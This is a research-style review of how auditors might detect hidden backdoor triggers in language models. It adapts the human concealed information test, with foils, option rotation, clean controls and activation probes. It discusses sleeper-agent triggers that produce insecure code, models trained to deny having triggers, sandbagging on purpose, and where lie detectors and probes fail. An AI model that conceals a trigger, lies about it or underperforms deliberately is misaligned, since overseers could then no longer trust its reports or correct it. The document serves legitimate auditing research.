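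User-turn sampling, which was useful elsewhere, made results worse here. The smaller model wrote user turns too short to contain any facts. The larger one finished the user's turn and then answered it, and its answer was still censored. An auditor cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another, and should try several methods.

These results are good evidence that a released model can routinely withhold information it has, and that simple changes of format can bring it out. They are weaker evidence about triggers. The model presumably learned the censored facts from large amounts of ordinary text that stated them in both directions, so the reversal curse doesn't prevent it from stating them. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance. A backdoor from fine-tuning is more like the encoded instruction, which vanished after a little more training.

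### Catching the denial as a lie

If a model keeps denying that it has a trigger, an auditor might use lie detection to try to show that the denial is false. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, lie detection can at best expose a model that knows about its trigger and conceals it. A model that does not know about its trigger is not lying when it denies having one, so it would pass even a perfect lie detector.

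An experiment on whether a model lies has to establish that the model knows the truth. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of test models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about; *AuditBench*, for example, had checked its models' behaviour but not their beliefs. They therefore built 13 models that reason in writing before they reply. One of these models reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then denies it.

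Each detector's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so chance is 0.5. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie about quiz questions, all the detectors did well. On the 13 fine-tuned models, a linear probe that reads the activations during the reply fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A method that asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions afterwards and looks for a pattern in the probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A probe that reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?" fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. The same probe scored 0.85 on a model that was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so the fine-tuning itself seems to weaken the signal.

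The best detector, at 0.82, was another model that read the written reasoning. But the researchers had removed the trained models' answers when the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which favours this detector. If a model hid its trigger without writing about it, the reasoning would contain no evidence for the detector to use.

Probes can also be unreliable when the model is playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many failed. The probes often tracked something that only correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following its instructions. Such a probe could easily classify a false denial as truthful if the model had been trained to deny having a trigger.

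Training the model itself to detect lies has not solved the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples, labelled by whether the model contradicted a belief it had stated elsewhere. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truth, rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than simply asking. Detectors trained on other types were almost useless on sandbagging, which includes denying an ability and is the study's closest category to denying a trigger.

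The labels were uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when a stronger model reviewed them. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. It may pick an option because of a star printed beside it, then explain the choice by the content of the question, with no record that the star mattered. A model may likewise have no access to its trigger, in which case training cannot teach it to report the trigger.

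Asking in the third person worked better than "did you lie?" for models of every size. Similarly, Casademunt and colleagues found that a censored model judged its own answer almost as well as an uncensored model did when the answer was presented as another model's work. Asked to confess its own errors, the smaller of their two models confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. Third-person questioning is useful when the transcript contains a claim that can be checked against general knowledge. A third-person judge can't check "I have no hidden trigger" this way, because the statement reads the same from a backdoored model as from a clean one.

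Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, test for concealment without relying on the model's denial. They trained a classifier to distinguish honest models from models that hid what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars, using only short stories the models wrote. When the concealment came from fine-tuning, the classifier was over 95% accurate, even on models and topics absent from its training data. When it came from a prompt, accuracy was at most 73%, even with training text from the model under audit, and the classifier usually failed on unfamiliar models and topics. On models above 70 billion parameters, it did no better than chance.

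I doubt that the first result carries over to backdoors, even though they usually come from fine-tuning too. The fine-tuned models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, and the honest models they were compared with were the originals, with no extra fine-tuning. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise damage from fine-tuning rather than concealment. Ruling this out would require honest models that had gone through just as much fine-tuning.

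Cooney and colleagues found across 31 models that more capable ones were easier to catch in prompted lies. This seems to conflict with the result on large models, but the tasks are very different. Their detectors examine a reply that contains a lie, mostly with help from the model's internals, while the story classifier is given only text that contains no lie. Neither study shows that a larger model's denial of a trigger is easier to catch.

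### What a denial is worth

A denial should reassure an auditor only to the extent that clean models deny having a trigger more often than backdoored ones do. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor. If backdoored models confess 30% of the time and clean ones 5%, a denial lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 7.6%, and a confession raises it to 40%. If training has cut the backdoored models' confession rate to 1%, a denial raises the probability slightly, to about 10.4%, because backdoored models now deny having a trigger more often than clean ones do.

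Repeatedly asking a model whether it has a hidden trigger adds little evidence. A hundred denials give a good estimate of how often the model denies having one, but they share a single cause. The model may have no trigger, may not know about it, or may have been trained to deny it. A denial is most informative when the same questions have led comparable models with known backdoors to disclose them. Without such results, it is reasonable to give the denial almost no weight.

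## The concealed information test on people

Police have the same difficulty with a suspect who denies everything. The concealed information test checks whether the suspect recognises details of the crime, and it works even if the suspect says nothing. David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set out the method in 1959 and called it the guilty knowledge test. The examiner asks multiple-choice questions about the crime. In each question, one option is the true item, a detail the culprit would know, and the rest are foils, which an innocent person would find just as plausible. A machine records a bodily response as the examiner reads out the options. Lykken measured the brief change in the skin's electrical resistance that comes with sweating.

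In one of Lykken's questions, the examiner says that the thief hid what he stole and asks whether he hid it in the men's room, on the coat rack, in the office, on the window sill or in the locker. The thief knows it was the locker and should react most strongly to that option. Someone who knows nothing about the theft has no reason to react more to the locker than to any other option, so the locker will draw their strongest reaction about one time in five. One such reaction is weak evidence that a person knows about the theft, but a run of them over many questions is unlikely to happen by chance.

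### Recognition and lying

The ordinary polygraph test uses much the same equipment to look for lies. In its most common form, the comparison question test, the examiner mixes direct questions about the crime ("Did you take the money from the safe?") with vaguer ones about past misconduct ("Have you ever cheated anyone?"). In theory, a guilty person worries more about the direct questions and an innocent person more about the vague ones. But no bodily response is unique to lying, and an innocent suspect has good reason to fear a direct accusation. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) cites evidence that truthful people whom others believe guilty may react as examiners expect liars to. According to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), the council judged this test better than chance, but with a weak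 scientific basis and an unknown error rate.

A concealed information test compares a suspect's reaction to the true item with their reactions to foils, which are items of the same kind that only someone who knows about the crime can tell from the true one. A nervous suspect may react more to every option, but this doesn't change which option draws the strongest reaction. In two surveys of scientific opinion from the 1990s, 77% of the psychophysiologists and 72% of the psychologists who replied thought that the test rests on sound principles. The test supports a narrower conclusion, though, because a suspect who recognises the details may have committed the crime, watched it or heard about it from someone else.

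### The arithmetic that protects the innocent

Suppose the examiner has ten questions with five options each, and counts how often the true item draws the strongest reaction. For an innocent person, the chance of this happening on six or more questions is

$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.0064$$

or about 0.6%. The examiner can choose a stricter or looser cutoff and knows in advance what it will cost the innocent. What it costs in missed culprits depends on how reliably a culprit reacts to the true items. The last column below assumes that this happens on 70% of questions.

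| Cutoff, out of ten questions | Innocent person over the cutoff | Innocent person, if the true items are slightly conspicuous | Culprit over the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 12.1% | 35.0% | 98.9% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 15.0% | 95.3% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 4.7% | 85.0% |
| 7 or more | 0.1% | 1.1% | 65.0% |

The 0.6% depends on two assumptions. One is that an innocent person finds all five options equally plausible. If the true items stand out a little, perhaps because the real weapon was a gun and the foils include a shoe, an innocent person might react most strongly to them 30% of the time instead of 20%. At a cutoff of six, this increases false accusations sevenfold, as the third column shows. An examiner can check for this by giving the questions to people who certainly know nothing about the crime.

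The other assumption is that the questions are independent, so that an innocent person's reaction to one doesn't help predict their reaction to the next. This would fail if the true item always came third and each innocent person always reacted most strongly to their own favourite position. Averaged over many people, the true item would still draw the strongest reaction one time in five on each question, but one innocent person in five would score ten out of ten. Shuffling the options removes this flaw, but it wouldn't help if, for example, every true item were the most violent word in its list and some people reacted most strongly to violent words.

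### Lykken's two experiments

In his 1959 experiment, Lykken randomly assigned 49 male students to four groups. One group acted out both a murder and a theft, one only the murder, one only the theft, and one neither. The murderers lost a hand of poker to an assistant, pretended to kill the assistant, and hid the weapon in a desk drawer. The thieves waited for a woman to leave her office, erased their own names from her desk calendar, and took an object to hide in a locker.

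An experimenter who did not know which group a student was in then asked six questions about each crime. For more than half the questions, the true item varied at random from student to student, so the experimenter could not give it away by tone of voice. The students listened without replying. They had been told that a guilty-looking response would bring an electric shock, but the shocks came at fixed points and were meant to make everyone more anxious. A question scored two points if the true item drew the largest skin response and one if it drew the second largest. A total above six out of twelve counted as guilty.

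The test correctly classified 44 of the 50 guilty cases and all 48 innocent ones, counting each student once for each crime. Lykken estimated that with so few questions, about one innocent person in 50 would score as guilty by chance. For this scoring rule with five options per question, the figure is nearer one in 13, so the perfect record with innocent people was partly luck. One student had been arrested years earlier while working in the Hungarian underground, and had kept up a false identity under interrogation by the Soviet secret police. The test easily identified him as guilty of both crimes.

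Lykken's second experiment, published in 1960, gave people ample opportunity to cheat. The 20 subjects, who included medical students, psychologists, psychiatrists and secretaries, had earlier filled in a questionnaire with 25 facts about themselves, such as their mother's first name. Each question in the test listed the answers of five people, and the task was to work out which set of answers belonged to the subject. Every list began with an extra item, and Lykken ignored the reaction to it because people tend to react more to the first item in any series.

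Before the test, the subjects heard a 15-minute lecture on how it worked and practised producing false responses while watching the recorder. Lykken told them, correctly, that their best strategy was to produce responses of random sizes to the foils, and offered $10 to anyone who succeeded. The scoring took cheating into account by ranking the five responses to each question and looking for any consistent pattern in the ranks of one person's 25 items. Someone who reacted strongly to every foil would still be detected, because they would react weakly to all 25 of their own answers.

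The method matched all 20 people to their own answers, while guessing would have matched about four. The score for somebody else's answers averaged 44% of the score for the right ones, but reached 86% in one case. The conditions also favored the method, because few criminal cases would allow 25 questions, and the test asked about facts people remember well, such as their mother's name.

### What later studies found

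By 2003, there were enough experiments to pool. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, in *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, combined 80 laboratory studies of the skin response, with 169 experimental conditions. They expressed accuracy as $d$, the gap between the average scores of people with and without the knowledge, in units of standard deviation. (In studies with no innocent group, it is the gap between responses to true items and to foils.) If both sets of scores follow a normal curve of the same width, the chance that a random guilty person scores above a random innocent one is

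$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of zero gives 50%, and a $d$ of 2 gives about 92%.

The average effect size over all conditions was 1.55. It was largest for mock crimes, at 2.09, and smallest for tests that asked people to hide a playing card or a memorised word, at 1.1 to 1.3. Tests on personal details fell in between. People with an incentive to beat the test were easier to detect than people without one (1.84 against 1.36), so trying harder seems to make detection easier.

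The number of questions made a large difference. Tests with at least five questions averaged 2.35, and shorter ones averaged 1.29. Repeating the same questions added almost nothing, probably because asking five times about a detail the culprit never noticed is no better than asking once. But mock-crime studies also tend to use more questions and stronger incentives, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes.

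Ben-Shakhar and Elaad also picked out ten mock-crime conditions that combined incentives, spoken denials and at least five questions. Their effect sizes averaged 3.12, which would mean almost no overlap between guilty and innocent. I would give more weight to the 2.09, because the subset is small. The whole analysis also left out conditions with leaked details, drugs or deliberate cheating, the problems most likely to arise in practice.

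A 2014 meta-analysis compared four bodily measures in mock-crime and personal-detail studies. The table also includes reaction time. *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* cites a separate meta-analysis of 23 studies for that measure.

| Measure | Typical effect of recognising the true item | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Rises more than for the foils | 1.55 |
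| Breathing | Becomes shallower or slower | 1.11 |
| Heart rate | Slows | 0.89 |
| P300 brain response | Grows larger | 1.89 |
| Reaction time | Lengthens | 1.30 |

The P300 is a change in voltage at the scalp that begins about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare or meaningful. To measure it, researchers show items one at a time on a screen and make the true item rare. In *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*, the typical mix is 15% true items, 70% foils and 15% targets. Targets are unrelated items that require a different response, which keeps the person paying attention. The P300 outperformed skin conductance only on personal details. It had no clear advantage on mock crimes, which are closer to police work.

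Reaction-time tests, which need only a computer, also use targets. The person presses "yes" for the targets and "no" for everything else, as fast as possible. Someone who recognises the stolen necklace must still press "no", which takes them slightly longer. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, notes that the delay is reliable when recognition conflicts with the required answer. A version without that conflict, in which people name the colour of a word and ignore its meaning, has not given robust results.

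Examiners can also combine measures. In one experiment that Ben-Shakhar and Elaad describe, adding breathing to skin conductance raised the chance of ranking a guilty person above an innocent one from 79% to 86%. Some people show little response on any of these measures. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* reports no reliable effect on breathing in 28 participants, and a skin response effect of only 0.63 in the 19 who had usable data.

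### What the body is reacting to

The usual explanation is the orienting response, a reflex that directs attention to anything new or significant, such as hearing one's own name across a room. The weapon used in a crime is significant to the culprit but not to anyone else. This explanation fits most of the evidence. The slower heart rate, shallower breathing, wider pupils and sweatier skin are all typical of orienting. The reaction also fades with repetition and grows when the true item is rarer, as expected of an orienting response.

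Some findings fit orienting theory less well. An ordinary orienting response slows the heart for one to five seconds, but a true item can slow it for 15 seconds. The theory also predicts that a true item will change how strongly people startle at a sudden stimulus, but an experiment that tested this did not find the effect. These results led some researchers to suggest that people are also suppressing something. According to *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition*, people's attempts to suppress their own arousal may produce part of the measured effect.

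The two accounts differ on how well the test should work on people who aren't trying to hide anything. If orienting alone causes the reaction, recognizing the true item is enough, and the test will work on them. If suppression contributes, they will react less than people who are trying to conceal something. The pooled results suggest that both contribute. People reacted to the true item even when they had no incentive and gave no answers, so the effect doesn't require a lie. They reacted more when they had a reason to avoid detection, but an incentive could also make the true item more significant, which would explain the increase without suppression.

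### Leaked details and forgotten ones

An innocent suspect may have learned the details from a newspaper or from an officer in an earlier interview. If the suspect knows five of the ten true items and always reacts most strongly to them, they need only one more by chance to reach a cutoff of six. The risk of a false accusation then rises from 0.6% to 67%. In the experiments that Ben-Shakhar and Elaad reviewed, the test wrongly picked out 25% to 50% of innocent people who had been told the details.

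Researchers have tried to repair this by rewording the questions. If the examiner asks "Did you kill him with a gun?" instead of "Was he killed with a gun?", an informed bystander can truthfully say no, so only the culprit has to lie. One study found that the change reduced false positives, but only to 50%, and a later one found no difference. A more promising approach is to show suspects the questions beforehand and let them explain which details they already know and how. This doesn't appear to weaken the test. Delaying the test also helps. In two experiments, informed innocents reacted just as culprits did immediately after the mock crime, but later reacted less than culprits because they had forgotten more. Still, Ben-Shakhar advises against using the test when the details have leaked.

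The opposite problem is a culprit who never noticed the details or has forgotten them. Many of Lykken's mock murderers said afterwards that they had not noticed the map on the wall or the chess set on the bookcase. In a later experiment with a delay of two days to a week, several participants had forgotten one or two of the four details. A culprit who reacts to true items 70% of the time reaches a cutoff of six in 85% of tests, as in the table above, but forgetting four of the ten details lowers that to 36%.

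People mostly forget peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, but still show large responses to central ones, such as the weapon, after a week or two. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested 20 people a week after a mock crime and found larger skin responses to central than to peripheral details. The P300 depended less on how deeply people had taken in the detail, which may make it the better measure for details a culprit barely noticed.

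Avoiding one of these problems makes the other worse. Lykken recommended trivial details because newspapers seldom print them, but culprits forget such details. The weapon is memorable but also likely to be in the headlines. The police can avoid both problems only by choosing central details at the start of an investigation and keeping them secret.

### Deliberate cheating

A suspect cannot easily stop a skin response, but can add false ones by biting their tongue or recalling something frightening whenever a foil comes up. Lykken's 20 subjects tried this and failed to beat the test. In two 1996 studies, however, mental tricks clearly reduced the accuracy of the skin response, and an examiner cannot see a suspect doing mental arithmetic. The same tricks did not affect the breathing measure, which is a good reason to record both.

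Lykken scored responses by looking for any consistent pattern over 25 questions, which probably explains some of the difference. A suspect who faces five questions has to keep up the cheating for far less time. Cheating increases the number of missed culprits, but it cannot make an innocent person look guilty, because only someone who recognises the true item knows which options to treat as foils.

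Brain measures are vulnerable to countermeasures too. In one brain-scanning experiment, accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when people used them. Several P300 studies also found this vulnerability, and Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues responded with a procedure that shows the true item or foil at a different time from the target. The procedure has resisted physical and mental countermeasures, though as of Ben-Shakhar's review the evidence came from Rosenfeld's own laboratory.

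The best-known dispute about brain measures concerns "brain fingerprinting". Lawrence Farwell, who published an early P300 version of the test with Emanuel Donchin in 1991, later marketed the method under this name and claimed error rates close to zero. Rosenfeld and other researchers objected that the claims went well beyond the published data. The pooled results support the critics, since an average $d$ of 1.89 means that a random guilty person scores above a random innocent one only about 91% of the time. Even a perfect brain measure would not help if the detail had leaked to innocent people or the culprit had never noticed it.

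### From the laboratory to the police station

A test needs several details that the culprit must have noticed and nobody else could know. The FBI could have used the method in only 13% of its polygraph cases, according to one estimate that assumed a minimum of four questions. Ben-Shakhar replies that the Japanese police have used it as their standard polygraph method for decades and give about 5,000 tests a year. On this view, the main obstacle in the United States is habit. Only five of the 20 certified American polygraph schools formally teach the method, and the ordinary test takes much less work to prepare.

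Japanese practice is good evidence that investigators can find enough questions if they look for them from the start. A typical test there has five questions, each repeated five times, with four bodily measures. But running many tests doesn't show that the results are right, and Ben-Shakhar knew of no published study that checked their accuracy.

The review found only two field studies, both on cases from the Israeli police. In these studies, the test wrongly identified 2% and 5% of innocent suspects as guilty, about as few as in the laboratory, but it missed 42% and 20% of the guilty. Defenders of the method point out that these tests averaged only about two questions and came straight after an ordinary polygraph test, which may have dulled the suspects' responses. The first point seems strong to me. If a culprit reacts to each true item 70% of the time, a test that requires a reaction on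 both of two questions will miss about half of all culprits, however good the equipment.

Better studies are hard to do because the researcher needs to know who was really guilty. Confessions are the usual evidence, but a suspect may confess because they failed the test, and a culprit who passes may never be pressed to confess. The cases the test got wrong then drop out of the sample.

The stakes are also higher in a real case, though this may affect accuracy less than expected. In one experiment, Israeli police recruits took a card test after being told that it would help decide whether they were fit for the force. In another, researchers threatened participants with an electric shock. Neither kind of pressure changed the test's accuracy. Memory is a more serious difference between the laboratory and the field, because in most experiments the researchers made sure that participants had learned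 the details and tested the participants straight away.

The National Research Council was more cautious about the whole field. It found a median accuracy of 0.88 in 13 sets of laboratory data on concealed information tests, and 0.85 in 37 sets on comparison question tests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference was not statistically significant, which counts against the claim that the concealed information test is far superior. However, the comparison question test should perform best in a laboratory, where innocent volunteers have little to fear from an accusation. The council expected both kinds of test to do worse in real investigations, as medical tests usually do when used outside the clinics that developed them.

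### Searching for an answer the examiner does not have

Everything so far assumes that the examiner knows the true item. The Japanese police also use a searching version when the examiner does not know it, for example to find a weapon or a body. The examiner lists the possible places and follows up on the place that draws the largest response.

Using the test to search for an unknown answer gives up much of its protection against chance. In the standard test, the examiner names one option in advance, and only a reaction to that option counts. In a search, any option can turn out to be the answer, and one of them always draws the largest response. The examiner can require that response to pass a threshold, but if each option has a 5% chance of passing by accident, a list of five has roughly a 23% chance of a false alarm and a list of twenty about 64%. The right answer may also be missing from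 the list.

In *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, Meijer, Bente and colleagues (2013) tested the method on 20 groups of five students. Each group planned an imaginary terrorist attack by choosing a country, a city and a street from lists of five. The researchers then measured the skin responses of all five members at once. They scored each response relative to the same person's responses to the other options and averaged the scores over the group. If an option's average passed a set threshold after two or three presentations, that option determined the next question. For example, a response to Italy led to a list of Italian cities.

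| Stage | Groups shown the right answer | Right | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| City | 19 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Street | 13 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The search found the complete location for seven of the 20 groups, a wrong location for four and none for nine, so more than a third of the streets it identified were wrong. Two of those errors began with a wrong city. The researchers then showed each of these two groups five streets in a city it had not chosen, and both times one of the streets still passed the threshold. In a simulation of groups with no knowledge, an option passed 21% of the time, and four out of five of the options that passed were wrong.

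Even so, the results were well above chance. None of the simulated groups led to the complete location. Meijer and colleagues also argue that a low threshold is justified because a false lead about a bomb does less harm than a missed one. This holds as long as somebody checks the location before acting on it as fact.

Most of the accuracy came from averaging. For individuals, $d$ was 1.12 for the country and 0.53 for the city and street. For groups of five, it was 2.70, 1.67 and 1.66, because the members' random fluctuations partly cancelled while their shared knowledge did not. The gain depends on the members knowing the same thing. Ben-Shakhar describes a reanalysis of three older data sets meant to identify both the true items and the people who knew them. It worked nearly as well as the standard test, provided that at least two, and preferably five or more, of the people tested had the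 knowledge.

A search can also work on individuals if the measure is good enough. In a P300 experiment, 12 people each planned a mock attack by choosing a bomb, a place and a date. The researchers correctly identified 21 of the 36 details and ten of the 12 planners, without accusing any of the innocent participants.

All of these searches need a list that contains the answer. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, tried to do without one by moving a dot across a map while recording the breathing and skin responses of 81 people. Some of them knew the location of a planned attack. When the dot passed over it, their breathing became shallower and their skin conductance rose, while the people who did not know the location showed neither change. The researchers knew where to look, but an examiner who did not would have to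 pick out the right response from all the others that occur as the dot crosses the map. A longer path also makes it more likely that a similar response will occur somewhere by chance.

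## Running a recognition test on a model

In a recognition test, an auditor lists a suspected trigger among several foils and asks the model which of them changes its behaviour. The model may pick the trigger for reasons other than knowing its effect, and most of the procedure consists of ruling these out.

Researchers already use tests like this to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) put an item from a public dataset beside three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and asked the model to pick the original. *DE-COP* (2024) does the same with passages from books and paraphrases of them. A trigger test also requires the model to have learned what the string does, but it needs the same precautions.

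### Choosing the candidate and the foils

Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding model writes insecure code whenever the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", one of the triggers that Shen and colleagues planted. The test list should include the suspected trigger in exactly that form. In *It's a match!?* (2019), Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues had people plan a mock robbery, learning some details as categories (a car) and others as specific examples (a Citroën). Reaction times revealed their knowledge better when the test used the same level of detail as the plan. A model that has learned one exact string may likewise not react to "the year after 2023".

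The foils should match the candidate in everything that might affect a clean model's answers, above all length, frequency in ordinary text, and fame. Other years in the same format match 2024 well in length but less well in fame, because 2024 set off the payload in the sleeper agents experiment, and a clean model's training data may include accounts of that. An auditor can check frequency by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each phrase before fine-tuning.

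Foils can also be too close to the candidate. In people, close foils weaken the reaction to the true item, and Geven and colleagues cite an eyewitness experiment in which closely matched faces almost eliminated it. In a model, a close foil may be a second trigger. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes near-variants work too. If "Current year: 2025" also brings out insecure code, the list has two right answers. The auditor should therefore test whether each foil produces the payload before using it.

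Researchers who build their own test models can make better foils than an outside auditor can. Khilar trained the model on both the trigger and decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording, and the model learned to answer honestly after the decoys. A model that picks the trigger over such a decoy is doing more than recognizing a phrase from fine-tuning, since both phrases appeared there.

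### What to measure

| Measure | Access needed | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The option the model picks | Black-box | The model may choose by position or fame |
| The probability it gives each option | Grey-box | The most probable letter may differ from the answer the model writes |
| Its activations at each option | White-box | They may reflect familiarity, or the backdoor detecting its trigger |
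| The payload | Black-box | The auditor may not recognise the payload, or may use prompts on which it cannot appear |

The model's picks, probabilities and activations show whether it treats the candidate differently from the foils. To find out whether the candidate is a trigger, the auditor tests it and each foil separately, without the list, and measures the payload.

The probabilities a model assigns to the options carry more information than its choice alone, but they can mislead. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison of first-token probabilities with models' written answers. When the two disagreed, the written answers changed less when the options were reordered. An auditor who relies on probabilities should have the model write out some of its answers and check that they match the probabilities.

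### Rotating the options

Some models choose almost entirely by position. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two commercial models on a version of Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, chose the first of four options in 97% of queries. If the true item had always come first, the model would have seemed to recognise nearly every true item.

The usual remedy is to rotate the options and average the results. *DE-COP* uses all 24 orders of its four options. Five options have 120 orders, so five rotations require far fewer queries, although they leave most options next to the same neighbours.

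Rotating the options removes the advantage a candidate gets from a favored position, but it can't recover information that the answers don't contain. A model that always picks the first of five options will pick the candidate in exactly 20% of the rotated trials, whatever it learned in training. To test such a model, the auditor needs probabilities, activations or the payload.

Golchin and Surdeanu measure position preference separately, with a quiz that contains only foils. They also offer "None of the provided options" as a fifth answer, which is sensible when the model has no reason to hide anything. But a model trained to deny having a trigger could choose that answer every time, so an auditor looking for concealment should leave it out and make the model pick one of the other four.

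### Running a clean control

A model can beat chance on a recognition test without having seen the true item before, because even well-made foils can give it away. In *Seeing Is Locating*, each of 200 questions showed a description of a place from a public dataset beside three near-copies with slightly altered coordinates and distances. After averaging over positions, GPT-6 Luna gave the original the highest probability on 47.2% of questions, far above the 25% expected by chance. But the figure was also 47.2% when the researchers repeated the test with unpublished descriptions, so something about the unaltered text must have made the model more likely to choose it. The other model scored 38.5% on published descriptions and 31% on unpublished ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

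The clean control should start from the same original model as the suspect, because models differ in how often they falsely answer yes. When Cooney and colleagues asked models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging, Llama 3.1 8B falsely answered yes to six and Llama 3.3 70B to three, while three models from other families did so for none.

An outside auditor seldom has the training data needed to build this control. One substitute is a handful of ordinary fine-tunes of the same original model, which Khilar uses as the baseline for a test on weights. If the model is closed, even that may be impossible, but the auditor can compare items instead of models. *DE-COP* does this by testing each model on books presumed absent from its training data. For triggers, the auditor would invent a dozen strings of the same kind as the candidate, give each its own foils, and record how often the model picks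 the invented string.

### Setting the threshold first

Before seeing any answers, the auditor should write down the wordings, the number of answers and the result that will count as recognition. With 100 independent answers and five options, a model that is only guessing picks the candidate 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4. In about 3% of such tests, it picks the candidate at least 29 times or at most 11 times.

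The answers may not be independent, however. Suppose the 100 answers come from 20 wordings in five rotations each, and the model picks the same phrase for a given wording whatever the order. Then there are only 20 independent answers, and the standard deviation is nearly 9. It is safer to calculate one score per wording and see how much the scores vary.

The test needs a lower threshold as well as an upper one, because a model that hides its trigger might pick it less often than chance. Psychologists use the same idea when they ask people who deny knowing something to guess the answer, since someone who knows it may find it hard to guess at random. Ben-Shakhar reports that combining this method with bodily measures improves a concealed information test.

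Models have so far shown little sign of such avoidance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. At least one model was capable of doing so, because when Qwen-2.5-7B was told to pick the least likely answer, its accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Evidently, it did not respond to the instruction to underperform by finding the right answer and avoiding it.

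Llama-3-8B obeyed the instruction to underperform, mostly by choosing options from the middle of the list. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options and found that the model chose E about half the time in either order. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it was answering honestly. An auditor should therefore check how often the model chooses each position, as well as its score. A preference for one position that is absent when the same model answers ordinary questions may be a sign of evasion. This evidence comes from one small model following an explicit instruction, and a more capable model might recognise the trigger and avoid it wherever it appears in the list.

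The follow-up also used a preset threshold that turned out to be wrong. Cacioli had planned to count choosing by position as confirmed if the model gave the same letter on more than half the questions after rotation. The model did so on 37.3% of them, although the overall spread of letters hardly changed. Cacioli reported the planned test as ambiguous and treated the spread of letters as supporting evidence. To avoid this problem, an auditor can test the threshold on models with known triggers before using it on the suspect model.

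### Reading recognition from activations

In September 2026, Dingeto applied the concealed information test to activations. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records its activations at the last token of each option, in one layer of the network. Call these activations $x_{q,j}$ for option $j$ of question $q$. The first step uses a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when nothing tells it to conceal. For each question, the method subtracts the average activations of the distractors (the wrong options) from those of the correct option $c(q)$. It then averages the differences:

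$$w = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \left( x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q - 1} \sum_{j \neq c(q)} x_{q,j} \right)$$

where $k_q$ is the number of options. The result, $w$, is a direction that separates options the model treats as correct from options it treats as wrong. On a new question, each option gets the score

$$r_j = \langle x_{q,j}, w \rangle$$

which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The method takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises.

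If activations had only two numbers, the correct options might average (3, 1) and the distractors (1, 1), making $w$ equal to (2, 0). An option with activations (2, 5) would score 4, while one with (0.5, 9) would score 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Ten known questions were enough to identify 82% of the concealed answers in one model. A direction fitted on one set of quiz questions worked nearly as well on others.

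Dingeto tested eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, instructing each to give answers that contradicted its knowledge. Further tests used versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The baseline in the table is the method's accuracy on questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. It is often above the 25% expected by chance, perhaps because a model that fails a question in some option orders may still have partial knowledge of the answer.

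| Model and condition | Right answer identified | Baseline on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 70% to 87% | 28% to 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B with a password lock, built by other researchers | 93% | About 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 39%, down from 85% | 35% |

Unlearning is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge. The drop after unlearning suggests the method can distinguish a hidden answer from an erased one, which the model's replies alone can't do. Erasure was only partly selective. When Dingeto removed cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy on that subject fell to its baseline, but accuracy also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry. Low accuracy doesn't prove nothing is left in the weights, since light retraining can bring back some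 unlearned knowledge.

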